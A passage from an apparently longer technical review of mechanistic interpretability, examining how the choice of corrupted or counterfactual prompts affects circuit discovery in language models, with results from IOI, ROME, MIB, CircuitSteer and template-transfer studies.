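If different corruptions expose different components, a circuit's description needs to name the corruption as well as the task, such as IOI. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) state in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. They credit this point to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers ablate a model can greatly change faithfulness scores.

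Mueller and colleagues illustrate the claim with IOI. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object. The corrupted prompt also affects the score directly, because MIB's metric is the logit difference between the correct answer to the original prompt and the correct answer to the corrupted one. Changing the corrupted prompt can therefore change both the answer used for comparison and the zero point of the faithfulness scale.

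MIB assigns counterfactuals to every example in advance. If each team chose its own, a higher score could mean a better method or only an easier contrast. Fixing the counterfactuals removes that ambiguity, though it doesn't make the chosen contrast the only correct one. The benchmark's circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects and school science questions. For the multiple-choice tasks, some counterfactuals change the answer letters or the order of the options, and others change the meaning of the question.

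*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that kept MIB's mappings. The results include the usual version of EAP, which uses the counterfactual's activations, and one that replaces those activations with averages. The score is the typical distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across many circuit sizes, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the counterfactual version scored 0.03 and the average version 0.29. The counterfactual version also did better on the other ten combinations of model and task, though sometimes only slightly, as with 0.18 against 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions.

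This comparison favours the counterfactual version, because the organisers also ablated with counterfactuals when they evaluated the circuits, so they tested the method on the same difference it had searched for. The benchmark also has one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which makes it possible to check the edges themselves. On that model the average version did slightly better, ranking a true edge above a false one 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the counterfactual version.

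### Gaussian noise and token replacement

A prompt can be corrupted with random noise instead of different words. In ROME, their 2022 study of how GPT models recall facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as those of "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean activations to see which ones made the model recall the fact again. The largest effects came from early-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and they proposed that the model recalls the fact there.

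Noise is convenient because it needs no second sentence and the tokens always line up. But a noisy prompt has no answer of its own, and its embeddings are unlike any the model was trained on. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that with slightly less noise than in ROME, the model can sometimes still give the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda retested the ROME result using symmetric token replacement instead of noise, swapping the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the original data. One pair asks which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in, and each prompt serves as the clean one in turn. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak almost disappeared. When they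 varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. When they restored one layer at a time, neither corruption gave a strong peak in the middle layers.

They do not conclude that the original peak was an artifact, and noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

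IOI offers better evidence that noise interferes with the circuit itself. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After the swap, they did the same with the names' roles reversed. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after the swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise also made one early head that helps detect the repetition look as if it harmed the answer. In the Greater-Than task, replacing the last two digits of the starting year with "01" picked out several heads that earlier studies had found by other means, while noise picked out a mostly different set.

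The two corruptions may also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple leaves a famous landmark in the sentence, so the comparison concerns only which landmark it is. Noise can also remove the information that the subject is a landmark. Part of the higher peak could therefore come from recognising the subject as a landmark, which token replacement leaves intact. Zhang and Nanda's experiments do not separate this effect from the disturbance that noise causes.

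They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no similar word exists or the tokens will not align. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) look for circuits related to how useful a whole training example is, for instance how reliably a model learns its answer. No single word makes an example useful, so there is no obvious word to replace. They instead add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the entire example, which keeps its length unchanged, as EAP-IG requires. They then find separate circuits for the examples that score highest and lowest on each of three measures of usefulness.

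They tested these circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by switching off the 250 highest-scoring edges. The examples' usefulness scores then had almost no correlation with their original values, whereas the correlation stayed around 0.9 when they switched off 250 random edges. The highest-scoring edges clearly matter to the model, but they may not be specific to usefulness, because noise removes everything in the example, so an edge can score highly just by helping the model read the question. Consistent with this, all six circuits share a core set of edges in the earliest and latest layers and differ mainly in the middle layers.

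### Moving the letter or moving the answer

Two corruptions of a real sentence can also give conflicting results, even when they lead to the same wrong answer. A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to work out which option is right and then output the letter attached to it. Suppose the prompt states that an object is white, and the options are "(A) white" and "(B) grey". The right answer becomes B if we attach the letter B to "white" without moving the words, or if we leave the letters in place and swap the words.

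In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used both corruptions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with four options per question. They patched the activation at the line break after an option, where each model stores information about whether that option is correct. In one version of the test, they copied the activation into the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. They either copied the whole vector or changed the activation only along the direction that a linear probe had learned to associate with correct options. The table gives the fraction of the gap in the clean answer's logit that each patch restored.

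| What the corrupted prompt moves | Llama, whole vector | Llama, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letters | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| The words | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

When the whole vector is copied in Llama, the conclusion depends on the corruption. Copying it restores nearly the entire answer if the corruption moves the letters, but less than a fifth if it moves the words. Wong and colleagues suggest that the vector contains a lot of information about the option's content, which conflicts with the prompt it is copied into. In Qwen, copying restores more when the words move, so the explanation must depend on the model.

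The results for the probe direction are more consistent. It keeps much of its effect under both corruptions. In every case, patching it to the option with the same letter works far better than patching it to the option with the same words, which restored almost nothing and in one case pushed the answer further away.

Both corruptions also give the same timing. Wong and colleagues trained another probe to predict which of the four options the model would choose, and patched the part of the activation that this probe reads. With either corruption, patching after the last option had almost no effect, but patching at the final token before the answer had a large one. The probe can already identify the winning option right after the list of options, but only by its place in the list. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, the early activations still showed which option had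 won but no longer showed its letter, which became readable only near the answer. These two stages would have been hard to tell apart with a single corruption.

### Four ways to break a repeat

In the multiple-choice experiments, each corruption changes a different variable. In *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, several corruptions all destroy the same information. The paper studies ESM-3, a transformer trained on proteins, with amino acids as its tokens. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences between the copies. If a researcher hides one amino acid in one copy, the model can predict it from the other copy.

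To corrupt the prompt, Pomerants and colleagues altered the copy without the gap and left the rest of the protein unchanged. They compared the circuits that resulted from four ways of doing this:

- replace every amino acid with the one that most often substitutes for it in evolution, according to a standard table called BLOSUM62;
- replace half of the amino acids with their least likely substitutes;
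- shuffle the segment;
- hide the whole segment.

All four corruptions made the model much worse at filling the gap. As a control, the same changes were made to a stretch of the protein at the same distance on the other side of the gap, and these hurt its performance far less. The corruptions therefore worked by breaking the repeat, not just by disturbing the protein. Changing only a fifth of the segment had a weaker effect, and those versions were not used to look for circuits.

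For each corruption, Pomerants and colleagues ranked the model's components using attribution patching with integrated gradients, then took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. For repeats whose copies differ slightly, the likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits. The other corruptions gave larger circuits that contained most of the same components. When they evaluated each circuit using the other corruptions, faithfulness stayed about as high. They conclude that the choice of corruption affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

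The likely substitutes preserve much of the segment's chemistry, so the corrupted protein differs from the original in fewer respects. That could explain why the search picks up fewer additional components. Pomerants and colleagues went on to find neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, and substitutes that preserve chemistry might have favoured those neurons. To check, they repeated the neuron search with shuffled segments, which recovered 83% of the neurons found with likely substitutes and 74% of those matched to biological categories. The overlap is high, but about a quarter of the biological neurons were found only with likely substitutes.

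### When the contrast does not match

The corrupted prompts discussed so far are all edited versions of a clean one. Some methods instead compare two collections of text, so a researcher has to decide how similar the collections need to be. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Its method looks for features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. It links two features in neighbouring layers if they are active on the same input and point in similar directions. For each link, it subtracts the frequency in contrast prompts from the frequency in prompts that show the target behaviour, then keeps the links with the largest difference. Adding or subtracting these features while the model runs should strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

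Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed in Gemma-2-2B and changed only the contrast prompts. For toxicity, the targets were the beginnings of toxic web texts, and the original contrasts were harmless ones. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), the prompts were multiple-choice survey questions. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard overlap with the links found using the original contrasts, and effect is how much the intervention lowered the average probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer.

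| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The effect on toxicity persisted through every change of contrast text. With general web text as the contrast, the method found almost entirely different links but kept about 70% of the effect, partly because it averages the directions of all the features it keeps, so different features can give a similar overall direction. For sycophancy, both kinds of unrelated text reduced the effect to zero. A multiple-choice question differs from a Wikipedia article in its layout, its lettered options and its request for an answer. These differences all produce links that are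 common in the target prompts and rare in the contrast, so the subtraction can't isolate the links related to agreeing with the user. Toxic and harmless web texts have no comparable difference in format.

Even a new sample of sycophancy contrasts reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 threshold that Saadatinia and colleagues use elsewhere to count an effect, but two random re-splits of the target and contrast prompts gave an average of 0.073. Matching the format was therefore necessary in this experiment but not sufficient. The experiment also measures steering rather than faithfulness, so it shows when a contrast is good enough to change a behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than explaining that behaviour.

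### Whether the dependence is a defect

One defence of contrastive methods is that every causal explanation involves a comparison. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" explains why the model answers "Germany" rather than "America". A researcher who wants to know why the model names a country rather than a city needs another pair, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of".

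On this view, the IOI corruptions test different things, so the differences between them are not a defect. The results also fit together. The swap mainly finds the heads that direct the name movers, replacing the first two names finds the name movers themselves, and all of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped. The defence would be much weaker if the corruptions had produced incompatible accounts of the same heads.

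Some corrupted prompts give misleading results. When noise makes a helpful head look harmful, the result is wrong for any question about how the model handles ordinary sentences. The sycophancy experiment fails for another reason. It contrasts a survey question with an encyclopaedia article, so its result mostly reflects the difference in format. In both cases, the corrupted input differs from the clean one in more ways than the researcher intended.

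Two corruptions may test the same thing and still produce different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice of corruption can change the circuit for the same model and task, but their experiments suggest caution in interpreting such a change. They kept a copying task fixed and varied how common its tokens were in the training data, which gave 75 circuits across five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This is only indirect evidence, because they did not vary the corruption. The protein experiments give more direct evidence for the same caution when the corruptions all break the repeat.

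A list of shared edges therefore can't settle whether two corruptions reveal different mechanisms. A better test is to evaluate each circuit with the other's corrupted prompts, as Pomerants and colleagues did. If faithfulness holds up in both directions, the corruptions probably differ in how many extra components they bring in. If it drops sharply, at least one circuit lacks something that the other contrast requires. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes when exploring a model, because these make it easier to see what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Otherwise a component outside the circuit might supply part of the answer, and the test would not detect this because that part was the same in both prompts.

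## How pairs are written by hand, and what that costs

Each corruption needs its own set of pairs, which researchers usually generate from templates. They write a sentence with slots, list the words that can fill each slot, and use a script to combine them into hundreds or thousands of prompts. Finding a sentence and an edit that meet every requirement at once is harder than writing the script. The first attempt rarely works, and Conmy and colleagues describe researchers changing the dataset and repeating the search until they are satisfied with their explanation of the circuit.

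### Writing a task from scratch

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". For each stage of the work, the table shows a pair that fails at that stage, with the clean prompt first. The token split and scores are invented. Each score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

| Requirement | Pair that fails | Problem | Repair |
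|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is one token | "Correct this: The keys near the cabinet is old" / "Correct this: The key near the cabinet are old" | The answer is a whole sentence | Stop just before the verb and compare "are" with "is" |
| The template lets the edit change the answer | "The keys and the cabinet" / "The key and the cabinet" | Both need "are" | Use "near" instead of "and" |
| The words suit the edit | "The sheep near the gate" / "The sheep near the gate" | The two prompts are identical | List only nouns with a distinct plural |
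| The edit is minimal | "These keys near the cabinet" / "This key near the cabinet" | Two words change | Start both prompts with "The" |
| The token counts match | "The sculptors near the gate" / "The sculptor near the gate" | The tokeniser splits "sculptors" in two but not "sculptor" | List only nouns that are one token in both forms |
| The model gets the clean prompt right | "The keys near the cabinet" / "The key near the cabinet" | Scores of −0.3 and −2.5, so the model prefers "is" for both | Discard the pair or try other nouns |
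| The model answers the corrupted prompt differently | "The keys near the cabinets" / "The key near the cabinets" | Scores of 2.4 and 0.5, so the model prefers "are" for both | Discard the pair or try other nouns |

The researcher can check the first five requirements with a grammar book and a tokeniser, but the last two depend on the model, so a pair that passes for one model may fail for another.

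Choosing the edit is harder than the table suggests. Changing "The keys near the cabinet" to "The key near the cabinet" makes the subject singular, but it also makes the two nouns match in number. A component that detects whether the nouns match would therefore show up alongside the components that carry the subject's number. Changing both nouns, to "The key near the cabinets", keeps the mismatch but also brings in components that track the noun nearer the verb. Neither edit isolates the subject's number, but the researcher can run both and look for components that appear each time.

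As with IOI, the researcher should also use each pair in both directions, so that a component that always favours "are" is not mistaken for one that helps with agreement.

### Four datasets in common use

Much circuit research uses four tasks: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion (predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation) and subject–verb agreement. The greater-than dataset comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The agreement row describes the version that Hanna and colleagues used to test EAP-IG.

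| Task | Source of the clean prompts | Corrupted prompt | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15 templates with random names, places and objects | Three unrelated names | Every inserted word is one token |
| Greater-than | One template, 120 nouns and start years from the 1100s to the 1700s | The start year ends in "01" | No start year that is a single token |
| Docstring | One function layout with random argument names | Three versions, each replacing different argument names | Extra arguments rule out some shortcuts |
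| Agreement | 2,000 sentences from an existing dataset with varied structures | The subject changes number | The score counts only verbs that show number |

The IOI templates vary the order of the names. A widely used script labels the two orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the answer and B is the repeated name. The answer comes first in ABBA sentences and second in BABA sentences, so a model can't succeed by always picking the name in the same position. The templates also differ in wording, so the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged activations separately for each template when they ablated components.

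A typical greater-than prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien took their nouns from FrameNet, a database of word meanings, choosing things that last for some time, such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages. Choosing the years was harder because GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "41", but keeps common ones whole, including multiples of 100. In ordinary text, "17" is therefore never followed by a separate "00", so GPT-2 would not naturally predict "00" as the answer. The researchers excluded every start year that is a single token, along with the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer in the usual two-token form.

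The docstring task began with a search through code for predictions that a four-layer model made much better than a three-layer one. In a typical prompt, a function takes the arguments "files, obj, state, size, shape, option", and its documentation has already described "state" and "size", so the next name should be "shape". A model could get this right by finding "size" in the argument list and taking the name after it. If the documentation covered every argument, the model could also count lines or rule out names already used. The task was meant for studying the first strategy, so its prompts include arguments that the documentation skips, such as "files" and "obj". These extra arguments lowered the model's accuracy from about 75% to 56%.

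They then wrote three corruptions. One replaces the answer in the argument list, another replaces the two names before it, and the third replaces the same two names in the documentation. Each one lets them trace a different piece of information through the model.

Hanna and colleagues took their subject-verb agreement sentences from existing linguistic datasets, so they didn't need a new template. They switched the subject between singular and plural, then compared the total probability of all verbs that agree with it against the total for those that don't. Several of their other tasks were much smaller. Pairing capitals with countries gave 190 examples. The category-naming task had 198 after they dropped prompts on which GPT-2 small's probability for the right answers exceeded that for the wrong ones by less than 0.1. A gender-bias generator produced 2,704 sentences, but only 986 remained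 after they balanced the numbers of male- and female-stereotyped professions.

### How long it takes

Circuit papers tend to report how many prompts they used, but not how long the prompts took to write. The closest measurements of writing time come from other research on language models, in which people edited texts by hand so that the right answer changed. These edits are similar to corrupted prompts, but the editors didn't have to match token counts or check that a particular model answered correctly.

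Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited examples from ten existing test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Specialists made the edits, in most cases the people who had created the original test set. Each edit usually took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

Edits for sentence parsing took much longer, at 10 to 15 minutes each, so 1,000 would take roughly 170 to 250 hours. The annotator had to change which word a prepositional phrase describes while keeping the preposition. For example, changing "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the phrase describe the demanding instead of the talks. Only a small fraction of sentences allowed such a change, and the annotator then had to think of a natural replacement and mark up the new structure. These two sentences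 would also fail as a circuit pair, because "local US commanders" and "great urgency" have different lengths.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers instead. The workers spent about five minutes reversing the opinion in each film review, and about four minutes rewriting each sentence to change its logical relation to another sentence. At $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, the whole project cost $10,778.14. The researchers also read every revised review over four weeks and rejected about 2% of them.

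These figures do not transfer directly to circuit datasets. Changing "keys" to "key" takes seconds, while making a natural sentence satisfy every requirement in the agreement table could take longer than any of these edits. But the figures help explain why researchers rely on templates. Each hand-edited sentence takes about as much work as the one before. Wang and colleagues could test GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences because a script can keep filling the same 15 templates, though someone still has to write any different kind of sentence.

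### The author's assumptions

To write a corrupted prompt, a researcher has to decide before the experiment what the model responds to. In the agreement task, a researcher who thinks only the subject matters will change "keys", while one who thinks the nearby noun matters too will also change "cabinet". Anything the researcher doesn't think of stays the same in both prompts, so comparing them can't show whether the model responds to it.

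Two people given the same instructions may choose different edits. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and told both to reverse its opinion without making unnecessary changes. The Jaccard overlap between the places the two workers edited averaged 25.5%. Some workers inserted or replaced adjectives, others suggested sarcasm, and others changed the star rating. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. A circuit prompt is shorter still and has fewer possible edits, so two people writing one would probably agree more often, though they would still have to choose between replacing one name and replacing three.

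An edit can also change something its author did not intend. One edit tried for the docstring task replaced "param", the keyword that introduces each argument in the documentation, with "arg", on the assumption that the two were equivalent. But one of the model's early heads responds differently to "param" than to other words, so the comparison also picked up that difference.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) criticize activation patching in general for needing people to write templates and contrastive examples. They argue that this limits it to a few kinds of prediction, and that its results are subjective because they depend on the contrast chosen. Their example is the greater-than task. Using a method that traces a single prompt, with no corrupted version, they compared the heads that matter on ordinary prompts with those that matter when the start year ends in "01".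 The heads were almost the same, because choosing a year after 1701 still requires the model to compare numbers. When the start year ended in "00", the known greater-than heads mattered less.

The example supports Ferrando and Voita's point less strongly than it seems to. Patching detects a head if its output differs between the prompts in a way that affects the answer. A head that carries "41" on one prompt and "01" on the other is active on both, but swapping its output still changes which years the model favours. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the greater-than heads with this contrast. The "00" alternative also has a practical problem, since GPT-2 stores "1700" as one token, which would make the prompt one token too short. Ferrando and Voita are right that the choice of contrast prompt affects what the comparison means, but they did not show that patching with "01" misses the heads.

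*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) calls the usual workflow "hypothesis-driven" because it assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for every example in the dataset. The researcher groups prompts that look like one task to a person, and the algorithm averages their scores into one circuit. The workflow does not test whether the assumption holds.

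### What the filters remove

Each requirement for a valid pair also excludes part of the behaviour, most clearly the requirement that answers be single tokens. The answers in the greater-than dataset are the last two digits of a year, so it leaves out years that GPT-2 encodes as one token. These are the years that occur most often in text, including those of the 20th century. Rai, Geva and Yao follow earlier work and use only additions whose operands and results are single tokens. A circuit for such sums may not explain how a model carries digits across several tokens.

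Tokenisation can limit a task even without prompt pairs. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close brackets in code. They limited the task to between one and four closing brackets because the tokenisers split longer runs into several tokens.

The study by Rai, Moran and colleagues is also unusual in examining errors. All the GPT-2 models they tested got every four-bracket example wrong. A standard circuit dataset would have discarded those prompts because it keeps only the ones a model answers correctly, so it can't be used to study this kind of failure. The researchers looked at which tokens each component directly promoted, instead of comparing clean and corrupted runs. They found that some components promoted the right answer but that less reliable ones outweighed them.

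Filtering for correct answers can also undermine a task's purpose. In the agreement example, the researcher added "near the cabinet" to see how the model ignores a misleading noun. Discarding every pair on which "cabinet" misleads the model removes the cases where the model fails to ignore it. The remaining pairs may show how agreement works when the distraction has little effect.

Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model's answers to guide the edits, because the examples then reflect that model's quirks. This is a serious flaw in their case, because they were writing tests to compare models. Circuit researchers can't follow the advice completely, because a model that gives the wrong answer has no successful behaviour to trace. But they can report how many pairs they discarded and what those pairs had in common.

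Templates exclude other cases because nobody wrote them. No ordinary IOI template mentions the answer twice before the end. Wang and colleagues tested prompts that introduce John and Mary, add the sentence "Mary had a good day", and then have John give something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% on the original dataset. The S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, attended to the second "Mary" as well as to "John". This pattern does not occur in the clean or corrupted prompts they had used to find the circuit, and they did not fully understand what the model was doing. Still, they thought of the test because of what they had learned about the circuit from the narrow dataset.

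Longer and looser edits would add variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits by people or programs produce simplistic changes, and it generates looser rewrites as training data for classifiers. Most circuit methods could not use these rewrites, because they rarely keep each word at its original position.

### Why the same tasks return

A researcher testing a new algorithm needs pairs, and the quickest way to get them is to reuse a task that already has them. This affects which behaviours are studied. In *Circuit Condensation*, for example, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains models to carry out a behaviour with fewer connections. The method requires pairs that keep the same format but change the right answer, so the study uses IOI, agreement, docstring completion and the repetition of earlier tokens. These are all familiar tasks, although the study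 covers eight models from four families.

Sometimes researchers reuse the code as well. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) took an existing IOI script and changed its names, places and objects to match TinyStories, the dataset its models were trained on.

Researchers tend to drop tasks with few examples. Of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues had used, Wu and colleagues kept agreement, IOI and greater-than for their stability tests. They left out naming categories, matching capitals to countries, and gender bias because their datasets were too small. A script can generate almost unlimited examples for the remaining tasks, and each new paper that uses them adds results for later papers to compare with.

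Seth and colleagues call building pairs "the practical bottleneck" that has largely confined circuit discovery to these standard tasks. Their library, CircuitKIT, can build pairs from a user's data, while the other toolkits they compared it with require the user to supply both prompts. They add that writing new templates does not help a user whose existing data define the behaviour, because replacing those data would change what the user is studying.

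Some behaviours have no obvious pair. One example is following the instruction "Summarise this article in two sentences". Deleting the instruction changes the length of the prompt, so the tokens no longer line up. Replacing "two" with "three" keeps them aligned, but the comparison then shows only how the model represents the number of sentences, because everything involved in following an instruction stays the same in both prompts. The answer also can't be scored at a single token, because whether the model has obeyed depends on the whole reply.

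A researcher could reduce the problem to a pair such as "Answer in French: the colour of the sky is" and "Answer in Spanish: the colour of the sky is". This pair is valid if the language names and the two answers are all single tokens. It isolates the choice between French and Spanish, which is worth studying, but it would not show how a model recognises that a sentence is an instruction, or how it keeps following that instruction over several paragraphs.

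### The case for writing pairs by hand

One defence of hand-written pairs is that their narrowness makes an experiment interpretable. Natural sentences differ in many ways at once, whereas someone writing a template can decide exactly what varies. Wang and colleagues compare such narrow tasks to model organisms in biology, where detailed study of one species leads to discoveries that apply to others.

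Wang and colleagues used this control to study the S-inhibition heads. These heads could pass to later heads either the identity of the repeated name or the position of its first mention. The two signals normally change together, so they wrote sentences that separate them and patched the heads' outputs on each sentence into the original run.

| Names in the sentence that supplies the activations | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Average logit difference after patching |
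|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (original) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | John | First | −0.99 |

Changing the repeated name but not its position halved the model's preference for the right answer, while changing the position but not the name reversed that preference. The heads therefore carry information about both, but position matters more. Ordinary text would rarely contain two sentences that differ only in the name or only in its position.

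Familiar tasks also let researchers check a new circuit against heads whose roles are known, which they couldn't do for a new behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so Senthil Kumar could compare a new circuit with theirs. The method kept 24 heads, 17 of which had a documented role. At the same accuracy, a circuit from the unmodified model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

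This defence is strongest for claims about what a component does in the sentences tested. It gives less support to claims about a whole task, because the author also chose the sentences that represent that task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four common tasks to test this, and found that a circuit from one variant often worked less well on another.

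## Whether a circuit found on one template holds for others

A circuit found on a few templates can safely be called the model's circuit for a task only if the model handles other wordings the same way.

Circuits found on two templates can differ for several reasons, and comparing their lists of edges doesn't show which one applies. The model may process the two kinds of sentence differently. It may do the same computation on both but have several sets of edges that could carry it out, and the search keeps a different set for each template. Or the scores may be so noisy that a new sample of prompts from the same template would have changed the circuit just as much.

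### Trying a circuit on another variant

Rai and colleagues wrote their 32 variants so that the prompts in each comparison differ in one property. Some variants make a task harder, for example by putting three people in an IOI sentence. Others change the syntax ("John was given a drink by" instead of "John gave a drink to") or the vocabulary ("Person X" instead of "Mary").

Seven of the variants are of IOI, five are of addition, three are of completing a repeated sequence of names, and the other 17 are of entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which lettered box and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. If the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Rai and colleagues corrupted these prompts by replacing the letter in the unfinished sentence with one that isn't in the list.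 They kept the corruption rule almost constant within each task, so differences between circuits should come mainly from the clean prompts.

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from a second variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the second variant's own circuit. If the second variant's own circuit scores 0.90 and the first variant's circuit scores 0.80, the shortfall is 0.10. To judge whether a shortfall was larger than chance would produce, they resampled the test prompts many times and measured how far two scores for the same circuit could differ. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded this margin, which had a median of 0.056 but reached 0.219 for one entity-binding variant.

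The table counts each pair of variants once for each model Rai and colleagues tested it on. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
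| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but three-quarters of all the pairs are for entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. On sequence completion, every circuit transferred.

The largest drop in faithfulness that Rai and colleagues highlight came from changing which object the prompt asked about. Each prompt listed eight objects. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Two such prompts can differ by a single letter in the question, and few people would call them different tasks. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart, and the Jaccard overlap between the circuits fell from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

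If a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may share only some parts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. The IOI failures include the change from names to letters. Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for this test, because although its median was lower for pairs that failed both ways (0.45), it barely differed between pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54).

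Rai and colleagues had to drop one further comparison, in which the prompts named the boxes by colour instead of by letter. Qwen scored almost as high on the corrupted prompts as on the clean ones. This made the faithfulness ratio unstable and widened the margin for chance to about 1.22, too large for any plausible shortfall to exceed.

### How one circuit can cover two tasks

One response to this variation is to mix many templates in a single dataset, as Wang and colleagues did with their 15 IOI templates. The algorithm averages the edge scores and returns one circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks to find out what averaging does to different mechanisms. The table shows the result for Llama, where all three circuits have the same number of edges.

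| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had therefore combined parts of two circuits, and the faithfulness scores did not show this. The same could happen with two templates of one task if the model handles them differently.

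How well a circuit found on a mixture of tasks covers each task depends on that task's share of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with sequence completion prompts and varied the share of each. At 30% IOI, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. With no IOI prompts, it was worse on IOI than having no circuit. They warn that averaging across prompts may only partly recover a mechanism that few of the prompts use.

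Mixing does not always produce a combined circuit. When Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG, the Llama circuit from addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The original pattern held in seven of the nine mixtures they tried with EAP. It also held when they patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small, where the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

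### Families of prompts

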